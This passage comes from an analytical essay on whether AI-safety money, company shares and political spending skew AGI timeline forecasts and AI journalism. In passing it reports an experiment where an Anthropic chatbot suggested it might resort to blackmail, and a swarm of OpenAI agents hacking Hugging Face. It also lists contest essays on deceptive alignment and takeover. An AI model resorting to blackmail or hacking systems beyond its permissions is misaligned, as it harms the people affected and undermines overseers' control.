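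These rules came under attack after a Tarbell fellow wrote NBC News' *OpenAI accused of using legal tactics to silence nonprofits* (2025), which reported that OpenAI had subpoenaed at least seven nonprofits critical of it. *AI critics funded AI coverage at top newsrooms* (Tani, 2025) reports that OpenAI complained privately to NBC about who had paid the author, because FLI was both a Tarbell donor and one of the groups in the story. NBC quietly added a disclosure.

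OpenAI had a point about disclosure, since readers should have been told about the connection from the start. But the Future of Life Institute's money is less than 1% of what Tarbell has received. The institute's *Tarbell* (2025) describes it as a $150,000 grant for a different programme, which pays established journalists for individual pieces about "current & future harms from AI". The story was about subpoenas, and according to Tani, OpenAI objected to the funding rather than the reporting.

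Crosson called it telling that OpenAI had tried to discredit the reporting instead of addressing its findings. People familiar with the arrangements at Bloomberg, NBC and Vox Media stressed that the outlets' own editors supervised the fellows, but none would discuss this on the record. An executive at another outlet that hosted fellows said OpenAI was "looking for a conspiracy, instead of inward". Tani, who covers the media for Semafor, thought the fellows had produced newsworthy scoops, some of them critical of Anthropic. But he advised editors to think twice about reporters whose pay came from a group with a point of view. Semafor had briefly taken a Tarbell fellow and ended the agreement before publishing any of the fellow's work.

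Conservative outlets have continued the criticism. In September 2026, *Anthropic allies are behind 'independent' groups ringing AI alarm bells* (Crozier, 2026) tied organisations that warn about AI to backers of Anthropic. The Dossier's *$7,600 Per Doomer Dispatch*, named after Tarbell's average payment for a story, argues that the independence rules don't stop Tarbell from shaping coverage, because it can do so by choosing which proposals to fund, without editing the stories.

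That argument is right about selection. *Tarbell Center offering grants for AI reporting* (Roush, 2026) lists the subjects Tarbell wanted in one round of grants: AI companies, policy and politics, explainers, government and military uses, labour, and China. A reporter with a good idea about AI in cancer screening would have had a harder time getting a grant. But AGI forecasts aren't on the list either, although an explainer could include one.

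The only published review of what fellows write, the Washington Examiner's *Tech donors fund media fellowship shaping coverage of their pet issue*, found that AI safety and regulation were among the most frequent topics in articles by the 2025 fellows. The examples include deepfakes, cheating, bigotry in AI models, the energy that data centres use and chatbots that might encourage self-harm. Most of these are the present harms that ethics scholars accuse safety donors of ignoring. The review also does not report when the fellows, or the experts they quoted, expected AGI.

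Tarbell's own fundraising comes closer to the accusation. In an appeal to donors, the Tarbell Center (2025) wrote that advanced AI could arrive in 5 to 20 years. It said newsrooms would fail to cover AI urgently enough partly because journalists doubted that "transformative AI" could come within 20 years or threaten society, and it attributed some of this doubt to their unfamiliarity with the evidence. Tarbell therefore has a view about dates and hopes more reporters will take it seriously. But the view is fairly loose, since a reporter could accept that AGI might arrive by 2045 and still think that claims about 2028 were absurd.

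Journalism funding can also go to critics of the funder's own field. Transformer's *Editorial standards and ethics* discloses that the publication is a Tarbell project with Coefficient Giving as its main funder. Transformer still ran an article about the dangers of the AI safety field's insularity.

Tarbell is now moving from funding individual reporters to funding whole newsrooms. *Tarbell Center pledges $10 million for AI journalism by end of 2027* (Abu-Fadel, 2026) reports that it had committed only about $400,000 in journalism grants over the previous four years. The first award from the new fund is $480,000 for *Machine Gods*, an NPR video podcast by Kevin Roose and Casey Newton, and another $250,000 will go to NPR's desk covering power and influence. Tarbell asks newsrooms to disclose the support, and Roose said Tarbell had not interfered when Newton worked with it before. Creative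 Writing News lists Newton among the judges of Tarbell's smaller reporting grants, which are a separate programme, but listeners would probably want to know about his role.

### How to compare fellows with their colleagues

No published study seems to compare fellows' coverage of AGI timelines with that of their newsroom colleagues. The closest evidence is a remark on Manifund by Marius Hobbhahn, an AI safety researcher whom several fellows had interviewed. He found their articles more accurate than the average journalist's and their questions often critical. Hobbhahn had recommended a $10,000 donation to Tarbell, so he is not a neutral judge, and his remark was about accuracy in general, not AGI timelines specifically.

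A proper comparison would be fairly cheap. Researchers would collect every article about AI that a host newsroom published during a fellowship, remove the bylines, and ask readers to record each date given for AGI and whether the article also quoted someone who disagreed. They would then compare the fellows' articles with those by colleagues on the same beat. Comparing whole newsrooms would mislead, because an investigation of subpoenas is much less likely to mention AGI than a profile of an AI company's chief executive.

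Suppose the true share of articles giving a date for AGI was 10% for fellows and 5% for their colleagues. The study would need about 435 articles from each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. The 16 fellows of 2025 would have had to write about 27 each, which is easily done in nine months. In practice the study would need more articles, because those by the same reporter tend to resemble one another.

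A difference could still come from how Tarbell selects fellows rather than from its course. To find out, Tarbell could ask all its finalists, including those it later rejects, for a forecast before it chooses the fellows and again a year later.

The study should also compare the dates that fellows' articles give for AGI with the range found in surveys of researchers, because the dates matter more for judging amplification than how often they appear.

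### Paying online creators

Safety groups have also begun paying video creators. A Washington Post report from April 2026, carried by The Philadelphia Inquirer, described the Frame Fellowship, an eight-week programme in Berkeley that required creators to devote 60% of their content during those weeks to AI's effects on society. That content could cover job losses as well as catastrophe. FLI had funded 30 projects since 2025 and planned to spend $100,000 a month. ControlAI worked with creators on titles such as "This 17-Second Trick Could Stop AI From Killing You", and its sponsored videos had reached far more people than its own channel.

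Here the sponsor openly pays for a topic. It is less clear what the creators would have said without the money, because sponsors tend to approach science educators and people who already post about AI. Hank Green, whose science show took ControlAI's money, told the reporter that he leaned towards thinking it "silly to think AI would kill us". The payment evidently didn't stop him from saying so, though he said it in a statement to a newspaper and not in the sponsored video.

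Creators can also gain viewers and advertising revenue by sounding alarming, whether or not they have a grant. Drew Spartz, who runs a YouTube channel about AI safety, made a video about an experiment in which one of Anthropic's chatbots suggested it might resort to blackmail. The video flopped until he replaced "blackmail" in the title with "murder", a detail he had found deep in the research paper. It then drew 10 million views.

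These campaigns are mainly about danger. The Future of Life Institute (FLI) uses its *Digital Media Accelerator* to ask for content on loss of control, harmful incidents and the race to replace people, and it requires creators to disclose its support. FLI says on the program's page that companies are racing to build AGI, and it suggests a podcast on "progress towards AGI" as something it might fund. Such a podcast would probably discuss timelines, and some videos that safety groups back are about how fast AI is improving. But FLI doesn't ask creators on that page to give or endorse a date for AGI. The content could make an audience more afraid of AGI without making them more certain about when to expect it.

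The fear had not spread very far by then, either. The Seismic Foundation, a group of marketing specialists who work on AI safety, found that the public ranked existential risk last among possible concerns about AI, behind job losses and damage to human relationships.

### Journalism money from other interests

AI companies fund journalism too. *OpenAI adds another $10 million to Lenfest AI fellowships* (Abu-Fadel, 2026) reports that OpenAI has doubled its support for a programme of AI fellowships at local news organisations. The new $10 million equals Tarbell's whole fund, but half of it is credit for OpenAI's own products. OpenAI also bought TBPN, a daily technology talk show, for a price reportedly in the "low hundreds of millions", according to Semafor's *OpenAI's talk show acquisition points to the industry's image problem* (2026). By comparison, FLI's creator programme spends $100,000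 a month, or $1.2 million a year.

Industry groups have hired influencers as well. *OpenAI, Palantir, Andreessen Horowitz-Funded Dark Money Network Pushed Deceptive, Unethical Influencer Ad* (2026), a press release from the Tech Oversight Project, a campaign group, cites a WIRED investigation of Build American AI, the nonprofit arm of Leading the Future. The Tech Oversight Project accuses the nonprofit of using undisclosed advertisements on TikTok and Instagram to reach left-leaning audiences. If this is true, those viewers were less able to discount the message than viewers of a video that named FLI as its sponsor.

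People who reject the AGI framing also have a fellowship. The Pulitzer Center's *As Big Tech's Warnings Make Headlines, Meet the New AI Accountability Fellows* introduces nine journalists who will each receive up to $25,000 to investigate AI's present effects. The centre says it supports such work at a time when technology companies are "pushing inevitability and extinction narratives". Its fellows would make a useful second comparison group for Tarbell's, because they were also chosen and paid by a sponsor, but one that hopes for a different kind of story.

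## Company money: election spending and donors who own AI shares

Defenders of AI safety often reply that if money distorts forecasts of AGI, the AI industry is the more likely source, because it has far more money. Anthropic listed its shares on the Nasdaq on November 19, 2026. It raised $81.3 billion in the largest initial public offering in history, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). That is about 45 times the roughly $1.8 billion that the main AI safety funders expected to give in 2026.

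Revenue is a fairer comparison with funders' yearly giving, because a share sale of that size happens only once. Dina (2026), in *An important barometer for investors' AI appetite*, puts Anthropic's revenue for the first half of 2026 at $16.3 billion, about 18 times what the safety funders would give in six months.

Neither ratio measures spending on persuading people that AGI is near, because AI companies spend heavily on computing and staff, and safety funders spend heavily on technical research. The two sides' election spending is easier to compare, and the amounts are much closer.

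### What a company gains from a near date

At its peak on the first day of trading, Anthropic was worth more than $2 trillion. The growth rates Dina gives imply third-quarter revenue of about $17 billion, so investors were paying nearly 30 times annual sales at that rate. Someone who expects AGI within three years could easily justify that price, since a company that can sell the work of any office worker has an enormous market. A company about to sell shares therefore has a good reason to encourage that belief.

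The price doesn't prove that investors hold this view, though, because an investor with no opinion about AGI might pay a great deal for Anthropic's growth. Its revenue grew 47% between the second and third quarters, and a year at that pace would multiply its sales by 4.7.

Talk of danger is riskier for a company. If its leaders say the technology could kill everyone, legislators may ask why anyone is allowed to build it. Protesters outside the Nasdaq on the day of the listing were already calling for a freeze on AI. The most profitable message is probably that AGI is near and that this particular company can be trusted with it, while safety groups gain more from saying that AGI is near and dangerous.

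AI companies and safety groups have opposite interests on the question of danger, so each has a reason to check the other's claims about it. But both gain if people believe AGI is near, and neither gains much from showing that the other's date is too early. The companies' incentive therefore doesn't cancel out the safety groups' incentive to name early dates, and may well add to it, which makes the reply about industry money weaker than it looks.

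Companies sometimes gain from predicting that AGI is far off, for example when they are fighting a bill that would regulate future systems. A company could tell investors that AGI is three years away and tell legislators that it is too distant to need a law. Comparing what the same executives told investors and legislators in the same month would show whether this happens. Share prospectuses would be especially useful, because companies can be sued for misleading investors in them.

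### Money raised for the 2026 elections

Two networks of super PACs and nonprofits fought over AI in the 2026 US midterm elections. One of them, Leading the Future, launched in August 2025 and wants light regulation and national rules that override state laws. Its main super PAC reported raising $50.3 million that year, according to NOTUS, a Washington news site. Nearly all of it came from Greg Brockman, his wife Anna, Marc Andreessen and his business partner Ben Horowitz, who gave $12.5 million each.

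The network as a whole claimed to have raised $125 million by the end of 2025. Its nonprofits probably account for much of the difference, but outsiders can't check this because the nonprofits don't have to name their donors. Axios' *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up* reports that the claimed total had passed $140 million by the spring, after Andreessen, Horowitz and their firm gave another $25 million.

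According to Curi (2026), in *AI safety money floods into political races*, Brockman had planned to give a second $25 million but withdrew it, partly because of a revolt inside OpenAI. An AI company's staff can evidently oppose its leaders' political interests.

Public Citizen's *Corporate Supremacist Super PACs Drive $500 Million Midterm Spending Surge* counts $60 million in election contributions from large technology and AI companies through March 2026, including $50 million to Leading the Future. That equals what Andreessen, Horowitz and their firm had given by then, so the count probably leaves out the Brockmans' contributions. Cryptocurrency companies had given $189 million, more than three times as much as the technology and AI companies.

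Other reported sums are only pledges. The Nation reports that Innovation Council Action, a nonprofit backed by David Sacks, pledged to spend $100 million on the midterms. It planned to score legislators on their support for President Trump's AI agenda and use the scores to decide whom to help or oppose. As a nonprofit, it has different filing requirements from a super PAC, and its pledge does not belong in a total of money spent. Meta has also set up its own committees for state elections, and totals for congressional races leave out their spending.

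The rival network, Public First, backs candidates from both parties who want stronger safeguards. Anthropic gave $20 million to the network's nonprofit arm, Public First Action, early in 2026 and was its only disclosed donor that spring. Dario Amodei later gave $1 million of his own money to the network's super PAC. Axios' *Pro-AI super PAC keeps $31M ready for the midterms* reports that employees of Anthropic, Google and OpenAI gave the super PAC more than $2 million.

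Sledge (2026) reports in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* that Anthropic gave money to the nonprofit on condition that it not be used on elections. The condition may make little practical difference, because if Anthropic's money pays for the nonprofit's other work, more of other donors' money is available for campaigns. In the second quarter, the nonprofit passed nearly $10 million to a super PAC that backs Democrats.

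Anthropic has shares to sell and is also the largest disclosed donor on the side that wants more regulation, which makes it hard to treat "industry" and "safety" as opposing camps.

### Money spent

The industry's network raised more money but spent it more slowly. Rogelberg (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI waged a $27 million proxy war*, cites Transformer figures showing that pro-safety groups had spent nearly $28 million by late June, compared with $22 million for pro-industry groups.

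Pro-safety groups outspent the industry's groups overall because of one race, the Democratic primary for New York's 12th congressional district. They spent $19 million there supporting Alex Bores, a state legislator who had co-written New York's AI safety law, and Leading the Future spent $8 million against him. Elsewhere, the industry's groups had spent about $14 million and the safety groups about $9 million. Bores lost to Micah Lasher, who promised to pursue the same regulation and told both camps that he wouldn't take his cues from them.

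By October 14, safety groups and individual donors had spent $48 million, according to Curi. That figure includes gifts from individuals, such as researchers at OpenAI and Redwood Research, whereas the June figure covers only political committees, so pro-safety spending did not necessarily grow by $20 million between the two dates.

After the vote, Stan (2026), in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*, put total spending by both camps' AI super PACs at $79 million across 68 House and Senate seats. The figure comes from a tracker run by Molly White, who had criticised both effective altruists and accelerationists. It is consistent with the totals in White (2026), *How crypto and AI lost the midterms*, where AI and cryptocurrency super PACs spent $250 million combined. Cryptocurrency super PACs spent $170 million of that, which leaves about $80 million for AI.

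The $48 million and $79 million figures cover different dates, and the $48 million may include gifts from individuals directly to candidates that the $79 million leaves out. The difference between them, $31 million, is therefore not a valid measure of the industry's spending.

The spending achieved little. Leading the Future put most of its general election spending into safe seats and finished with just over $20 million in the bank. The most it spent on a competitive race was $4.8 million for a Republican Senate candidate in South Carolina, who lost. Even Sam Altman said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

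Spending by each side seems to have prompted more spending by the other. Adam Kovacevich, a former Google policy executive, told Rogelberg that Leading the Future was a direct response to Anthropic's support for AI laws. Jacob Eliosoff, a cryptocurrency investor active in New York's effective altruism community, told Curi that he began making AI-related political donations after seeing what Leading the Future was doing. He feared that its money would frighten politicians into silence.

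These donors were fighting over regulation, and a candidate could take either side regardless of when they expected AGI. The spending is still useful evidence about motives. Brockman's gifts fit badly with Andreessen's theory that AI companies want regulation to shut out rivals. Anthropic's spending fits that theory better, but it also fits the simpler explanation that the company's leaders believe their own warnings.

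### Donors who own part of Anthropic

The accusation is more serious when it concerns people who fund AI safety while owning part of an AI company. Jaan Tallinn and Dustin Moskovitz are the most important examples.

Tallinn led Anthropic's first large funding round, which raised $124 million in May 2021, and is an observer on its board, according to *Who Funds the Watchdogs*, an article in a newsletter critical of the field. He had also invested in DeepMind, and by 2023 he had put more than $100 million into over 100 start-ups. He told Semafor, in *The co-founder of Skype invested in some of AI's hottest startups*, that he wanted to "displace money that doesn't care". He had hoped that owners who feared AI would steer its development towards safety, but he had come to think this plan had failed.

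Moskovitz and Cari Tuna moved a $500 million stake in Anthropic into a nonprofit vehicle that will reinvest the returns, according to *Meet the millennial Meta cofounder and ex-journalist wife* (Coacci, 2025). This removes most of their personal profit motive, since they can no longer spend the gains on themselves. They still have a reason to want a higher share price, because it would mean more money for the causes they care about.

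The stake has probably grown a great deal. The $83 offer price valued Anthropic at nearly $1.5 trillion. If the $500 million reflected the $183 billion valuation that Fortune (2026) gives for the company before its later funding rounds, the same shares would have been worth about $4 billion at the offer price. The true amount would be lower, because Anthropic has since issued new shares that diluted the old ones.

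Sam Bankman-Fried's exchange FTX, which invested $500 million in Anthropic, was a third large holder with ties to AI safety. Its stake was sold for $884 million in 2024 to repay FTX's customers (Fortune, 2025), so none of that money is available for safety grants.

Tallinn's case shows how such a conflict could affect a grantee. He is the main funder of SaferAI, a nonprofit that scores AI companies on their safety practices, and an Anthropic researcher sits on SaferAI's advisory board. Anthropic consistently ranks first in its ratings, but *Who Funds the Watchdogs* also reports that SaferAI has lowered Anthropic's score several times, from 2.2 to about 1.7 out of 5. Anthropic could rank first because it is more careful than its competitors or because the raters favour it. People with no connection to Tallinn or Anthropic could help determine which by applying the same published criteria.

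### Which way the shares push

A donor who owns Anthropic shares has two interests, one as an investor and one as a supporter of AI safety. The two agree about when AGI will arrive but conflict over what to do about it:

| If people came to believe that... | Value of Anthropic shares | Case for safety grants |
|---|---|---|
| AGI is near | Rises | Gets stronger |
| AGI is decades away | Falls | Gets weaker |
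| AI is dangerous, but careful companies can manage it | May rise | Gets stronger |
| Every leading company must stop training new models | Falls | Gets stronger |
| Existing safeguards are good enough | Rises | Gets weaker |

The shares therefore add to any bias a safety donor already has about the timing of AGI, but counteract any bias about a pause. They may also make a donor more supportive of rules that Anthropic could meet more easily than its rivals, the motive Andreessen attributes to the people he calls "bootleggers".

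Donors who own AI shares have a much weaker financial incentive to influence forecasts than to oppose a pause. If a donor with $4 billion in shares gave forecasters $10 million in the hope of profiting from an early AGI date, the share price would have to rise by 0.25% for the donor to recover the money. That would add more than $3.5 billion to the value of the whole company. Investors can look at Anthropic's revenue every quarter, so they are unlikely to pay that much more because of a nonprofit's report. If a law halting the training of new models cut the share price by 30%, the same donor would lose $1.2 billion.

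It is therefore hard to believe that anyone funds forecasts of imminent AGI to raise the value of their shares. Wishful thinking is a more plausible explanation, since people tend to accept good news about companies they own shares in.

It is at least as plausible that donors' beliefs about AI led them to buy shares. Tallinn invested because he already thought AI was a threat. Someone who bought shares in a small AI company in 2021 and also paid for research on the dangers of powerful AI presumably expected AI to become powerful reasonably soon. If so, the investment partly resulted from that expectation and is some evidence that the investor was sincere.

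The best test would be to compare donors' forecasts before and after they sell their shares. If owning the shares had shortened their timelines, their forecasts, and perhaps those of the people they fund, might move later after a sale. A donor could also sell because they had come to expect slower progress, so sales scheduled long in advance would be the most informative.

Tallinn owned Anthropic shares when he signed the 2023 pause letter from the Future of Life Institute, which he co-founded. This counts against the idea that his investments decided his views. A cynic could reply that the letter called for a halt only to the training of systems more powerful than OpenAI's GPT-4, so the pause might have given Anthropic time to catch up.

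On the other side, Holly Elmore, who runs the campaign group PauseAI US, has accused Coefficient Giving of refusing to fund her organisation "because they serve Anthropic's interests". Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they’ll give away billions. Where will it go?* reports her accusation and suggests that groups such as hers are unlikely to receive much money from sales of Anthropic stock. But a funder could turn down PauseAI US because it thinks protests don't work. Elmore's explanation would be more plausible if donors without AI shares funded pause campaigns much more often than donors with them.

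Many people who campaign for a pause also expect AGI very soon. If donors who own AI shares do avoid funding them, owning the shares could even reduce funding for the people who expect AGI soonest.

### The money that the listings will release

Donors who own AI shares will soon matter more than they have so far. Moskovitz's fortune comes mainly from Facebook, but the next large donors will have made their money from AI.

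Transformer valued the pledges by Anthropic's seven co-founders to give away most of their wealth at $37.8 billion when the company was worth $380 billion. The pledges would have been worth about $145 billion at the offer price in November, before allowing for dilution. Other employees have also pledged shares, and Anthropic has said it will match their gifts.

Alexander Berger's forecast of $40 billion a year in new philanthropy depended on OpenAI listing its shares as well. TNW traces the forecast to Nan Ransohoff of the payments company Stripe, who estimated that the OpenAI Foundation and Anthropic's founders and staff would have about $370 billion to give. Ten percent of that a year would be $37 billion. Ransohoff said the annual total could approach $100 billion if valuations doubled and donors gave faster. It could also be far lower if AI shares fell.

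TNW concludes that outside scrutiny of AI companies increasingly depends on those companies' share prices. If AI shares crashed after a serious accident, the money for investigating AI could shrink just when people most wanted an investigation.

The same dependence could affect forecasts. A nonprofit that relies on gifts from Anthropic's staff would lose income if investors decided that AI progress had stalled, and its donors might not welcome a report saying so. This incentive would be stronger than any from Moskovitz's Facebook money, because Facebook's success doesn't depend much on when AGI arrives. Taking Anthropic public doesn't quickly remove the incentive, since staff could sell only 10% of their shares on the first day.

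But this incentive is mostly a problem for the future, since most of the money only started to become available in November 2026.

METR told Transformer that it takes no money from AI companies or their executives, and that it has turned down other donations to protect its impartiality. It is still not fully independent of the companies, because it needs their permission to test their unreleased models. Epoch AI does accept money from large AI companies.

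### Coefficient Giving's answers

Critics sometimes treat Coefficient Giving as Anthropic's charitable arm. Karnofsky, who co-founded Coefficient Giving and is married to Daniela Amodei, has worked at Anthropic since January 2025. When Smith raised the suspicion, Berger replied, "We're definitely not the Anthropic Foundation." He said his organisation did not have the same personal stakes as others in the rivalry between Anthropic's and OpenAI's chief executives, and that it shares notes with the OpenAI Foundation, which had hired one of his colleagues.

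One recent case supports him. When a swarm of OpenAI's agents hacked the developer platform Hugging Face in July 2026, OpenAI asked Redwood Research to help investigate, even though Coefficient Giving is a major funder of Redwood. OpenAI would have had good reason to avoid Redwood if it thought the group was working for Anthropic. Still, OpenAI may have respected Redwood's technical work without trusting its donors.

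Coefficient Giving also admits that it holds a "concentrated share" of the field's philanthropic funding, and it has asked other donors to correct its blind spots. New donors would help most if they had made their money outside AI. If a hundred people with Anthropic fortunes replaced one donor with a Facebook fortune, the field would have more donors, but their financial interests might be more alike.

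Coefficient Giving's *Conflict of Interest Policy* requires people who investigate grants to disclose close relationships and financial interests, and to update these disclosures at least once a year. The legal team can then recommend an independent reviewer or require the person to withdraw. Staff also may not trade shares in companies on a restricted list.

These rules are sensible, but they apply to employees, and the published summary contains no rule about the main donors' shares. An employee with a few thousand dollars of Anthropic stock could face more restrictions than a donor whose foundation pays for the grants. Publishing the size of the donors' AI holdings each year, along with a fixed schedule for selling them, would deal with much of the problem. Outsiders could also use the sale dates to check whether anyone's forecasts changed afterward.

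## Which forecasts the largest funder has paid for

Coefficient Giving has published forecasts about AI since 2016, most of them under its old name, Open Philanthropy, so outsiders can check whether its funding has favoured predictions of early AGI. If it has, its own staff's forecasts should have moved earlier as the AI budget grew, its prizes should have gone to people who predicted AGI soon, and grantees who moved their predicted dates later should have lost support.

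### Four forecasts for 2036

Open Philanthropy first looked briefly at AI risk in 2015, while deciding whether to make it a priority. The following May, Karnofsky (2016), its leader at the time, wrote in *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence* that there was at least a 10% chance of "transformative AI" within 20 years. He meant AI that causes a change at least as large as the agricultural or industrial revolution. AI would probably qualify if it could do most of the world's full-time jobs for about the cost of employing people, or if it could replace human scientists in developing a technology of that importance. This bar is somewhat lower than AGI, because such a system could still lack many human abilities.

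Karnofsky had little faith in surveys of AI researchers. He thought most respondents answered without much thought, and that participants might favour early dates because they were unusually enthusiastic about the technology. He relied more on long discussions with three technical advisers, Dario Amodei, Chris Olah and Jacob Steinhardt. He described them as close friends he had met through GiveWell and effective altruism, and admitted that they were not a representative sample. This looks like a selection effect at the start, since the funder took advice from its own circle. But the number they arrived at was modest, and Karnofsky wrote that there was "no solid basis" for estimating the likelihood at all.

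Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at Open Philanthropy, produced a much more detailed forecast in 2020. She discussed the draft in AXRP's *Forecasting Transformative AI* (2021), a podcast transcript. Her "biological anchors" method estimates when somebody could afford to train a transformative model, in three steps:

1. Estimate how much computation the training would take with the ideas of 2020, using comparisons from biology. The lowest comparison is the computation a human brain does while growing up, and the highest is all the computation that animal brains did over the course of evolution.
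2. Reduce the requirement each year, because researchers keep finding more efficient methods. Cotra assumed that it would halve every two to three and a half years.
3. Estimate how much computation the richest project could buy each year, as chips get cheaper and budgets grow. The chance of transformative AI by a given year is the chance that the requirement has fallen below that amount.

Epoch AI's *Grokking Bioanchors* explains that Cotra also assigned a 10% probability to all of these comparisons being far too low. She arrived at even odds of transformative AI by about 2050. She defined transformative AI as software that could make the world economy grow ten times faster, at 20% or 30% a year, which would double its size in less than four years.

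The date depends heavily on the first step. If the computation required halves every two and a half years while the amount a project can afford doubles, the gap shrinks to a quarter every period, so a project that needs 1,000 times more computation than anyone can afford is about 12 years away. If the true requirement is 100,000 times higher, the date is about 21 years later. Cotra's lowest and highest comparisons differed by a factor of about ten trillion, which leaves plenty of room for a forecaster's intuitions or incentives to affect the result. Daniel Kokotajlo recalls changing her numbers to ones he found more plausible and getting a median of about 2030.

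Cotra had all this freedom and worked for the funder that critics accuse of rewarding early dates, but she arrived at 2050. Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, a retrospective on Scott Alexander's blog, praises most of her assumptions but concludes that a date in the 2050s "no longer seems plausible". If so, the funder's best-known forecast was too late, when the accusation would lead us to expect one that was too early. However, her definition is very demanding, and at least one commentator who used it still gave a median of about 2045.

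In 2022 Cotra moved her median to about 2040, partly because AI had done better than forecasters expected on some standard tests. Her most important reason was that she had changed her mind about what AI would need to do. She had been picturing AI that could do nearly everything a remote worker can do, especially in science. She now thought it would be enough to automate most AI research, because that would soon produce the rest. For example, if people needed ten years to build an AI scientist, and AI researchers made the work ten times faster, it would take one year.

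Lowering the bar is an easy way to produce an earlier date, so a reader who suspects that incentives affect forecasts has reason to look closely at changes like this one. Cotra announced the change and argued for it, so anyone who rejects the argument can return to the higher bar.

In March 2021, Cotra's colleague Tom Davidson made a forecast that set aside almost everything people know about how AI works and relied instead on how long ambitious research goals usually take, given the years and effort already spent. His central estimate was an 8% chance by 2036 of AGI, which he defined as programs that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as a person and as cheaply. He published a second report in June, on whether advanced AI could cause explosive economic growth, and a third in early 2023, on how quickly AI would go from doing a fifth of cognitive tasks to doing all of them.

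The first four forecasts all include a probability for 2036:

| Year | Forecaster | What would arrive | Chance by 2036 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | Karnofsky | Transformative AI | At least 10% |
| 2020 | Cotra | Transformative AI | About 15% |
| 2021 | Davidson | AGI | About 8% |
| 2022 | Cotra | Transformative AI, with a lower bar | About 35% |

The definitions differ, so small gaps between the rows mean little. But the estimates hardly moved during the funder's first five years of AI grants, when it went from a newcomer to the largest donor in the field. They jumped in 2022. Cotra had the same employer in 2020 and 2022, so her salary can't explain why she changed her mind. The job may help explain her initial estimate, because someone who thought AGI was centuries away would have been less likely to take it.

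### The opposite accusation

Eliezer Yudkowsky of MIRI accuses the same funder of favouring *late* dates. In *Contradict my take on OpenPhil's past AI beliefs*, Yudkowsky (2025) contends that before ChatGPT the funder based its grants on the mistaken beliefs that AGI was probably 30 or more years away and that the chance of AI ruining everything was below 10%. He says staff told him that MIRI should expect funding decisions to rest on roughly the views of Cotra and her colleague Joe Carlsmith, who had put the risk at about 5%.

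Several people with knowledge of the funder disputed this. One wrote that many staff privately expected AGI within 30 years, and that most of the AI safety money went to work aimed at scenarios where AGI arrives early and the risk is high, partly because staff thought they could achieve more in those cases. Davidson's 2023 report, which suggested a fast transition to powerful AI, came out two months after ChatGPT, but another person, who had helped build the model behind it, said the basic model had existed since December 2021.

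These replies clear the funder of Yudkowsky's charge, but they make the original accusation, that safety funding sustains exaggerated claims of imminent AGI, a little more plausible. If staff chose grants for a world in which AGI came early, they had a reason to prefer grantees who thought about that world, whatever the published median. But the funder also put its reputation behind 2050, so before 2022 any attention its best-known forecast attracted would have gone to a fairly late date.

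A commenter recalled a private talk given in 2018 by about two people whom Open Philanthropy treated as senior advisers, or at least worked with closely. The speakers wanted to take short AGI timelines seriously but asked for confidentiality, because they feared that publicity would persuade others that AI was important without persuading them that it was dangerous. This is one person's memory of an unnamed event, so it deserves limited weight. But a group that depended on public alarm about imminent AGI would have had little reason to ask for confidentiality.

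Opinions also varied a good deal within the movement. The same Effective Altruism Forum discussion includes results from a 2017 exercise in which eight staff at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute each drew a probability curve for AGI without seeing the others'. Their medians ranged from 2024 to 2079, with 2034 in the middle.

### A contest for people who disagreed

In March 2023 Open Philanthropy invited essays that might change its views on when transformative AI would arrive or how dangerous it would be. It received 135 entries (Schukraft, *Announcing the Winners of the 2023 Open Philanthropy AI Worldviews Contest*, 2023). The six winners shared $225,000 (Good Ventures, *AI Worldviews Contest Winners*, 2023).

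| Winning essay | Prize | Direction of the argument |
|---|---|---|
| *AGI and the EMH*, by Basil Halperin, Zachary Mazlish and Trevor Chow | $50,000 | Later: financial markets do not expect AGI within 30 years |
| *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, by Quintin Pope | $50,000 | Safer: human evolution is no reason to expect AI's abilities to leap suddenly beyond our control |
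| *Deceptive Alignment is <1% Likely by Default*, by David Wheaton | $37,500 | Safer: AI is very unlikely to end up deceiving its trainers about its goals |
| *AGI Catastrophe and Takeover*, by Zach Freitas-Groff | $37,500 | Safer: comparable cases from the past suggest a lower starting estimate |
| *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*, by Michael Cohen | $25,000 | Safer: AI that learns by imitating people probably won't destroy them |
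| *'Dissolving' AI Risk*, by Alex Bates | $25,000 | Safer: taking uncertainty about each step seriously makes low risk more likely |

Only the essay by Halperin and his co-authors is about when AGI will arrive. It uses the efficient-market hypothesis, the idea that prices reflect what investors know. People have less reason to save if they expect to be much richer or dead soon. If investors had expected AGI to bring either outcome soon, borrowers would have had to offer them higher interest rates. Rates showed no sign of this, so either AGI was not near or the markets were wrong. Several readers thought the markets were obviously wrong and were surprised that the essay had won.

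Yudkowsky regards the contest as evidence for his charge, because no prize went to anyone who argued for earlier dates or greater danger. Schukraft said the judges wanted the best challenges to their own worldview, so it was natural for the winners to be more sceptical of the risk than the judges were. But he also wrote that the essays hadn't moved the judges' views "a ton".

People who expected AGI late also complained. Ted Sanders had argued in his entry that leading AI companies' valuations and hiring implied AGI was not coming soon. When he didn't win, he pointed out that five of the six prizes had gone to essays on risk, and called this a bit disappointing for everyone who had written about dates. Marius Hobbhahn's essay, which argued that Cotra's method should give earlier dates, didn't win either.

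The funder gave a separate $75,000 prize to the Forecasting Research Institute, which had asked skilled forecasters and subject experts about threats to humanity in a 2022 tournament. Schukraft called the results the best recent challenge to the funder's view of AI. Open Philanthropy hadn't paid for the tournament, but in December 2022, two months after it ended, staff recommended $6.3 million over three years for the institute's later research.

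The prizes totalled $300,000, less than half a percent of the latest grant to Epoch AI. They are good evidence that the funder was willing to pay for disagreement and publicise it, but much weaker evidence of how it awards ordinary grants, because a funder could easily hold one contest for sceptics and still prefer believers when deciding whose salaries to pay for years.

### Grantees who gave later dates

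Epoch AI is a better test because it has depended on the funder for years and studies the pace of AI directly. In 2026 Coefficient Giving announced that the $68 million renewal was more than double its support over the previous four years. The earlier support was therefore under $34 million, or less than $8.5 million a year, compared with almost $23 million a year now.

Epoch's researchers have disagreed widely about dates. Matthew Barnett, who worked there, described his own model in *Updating my AI timelines*, with a median date of 2037 for transformative AI. In April 2025 Epoch's newsletter published Ege Erdil's *The case for multi-decade AI timelines*, which argued that AGI was decades away. Epoch's largest known grant followed the next year, which suggests that the funder did not punish it for publishing a late forecast.

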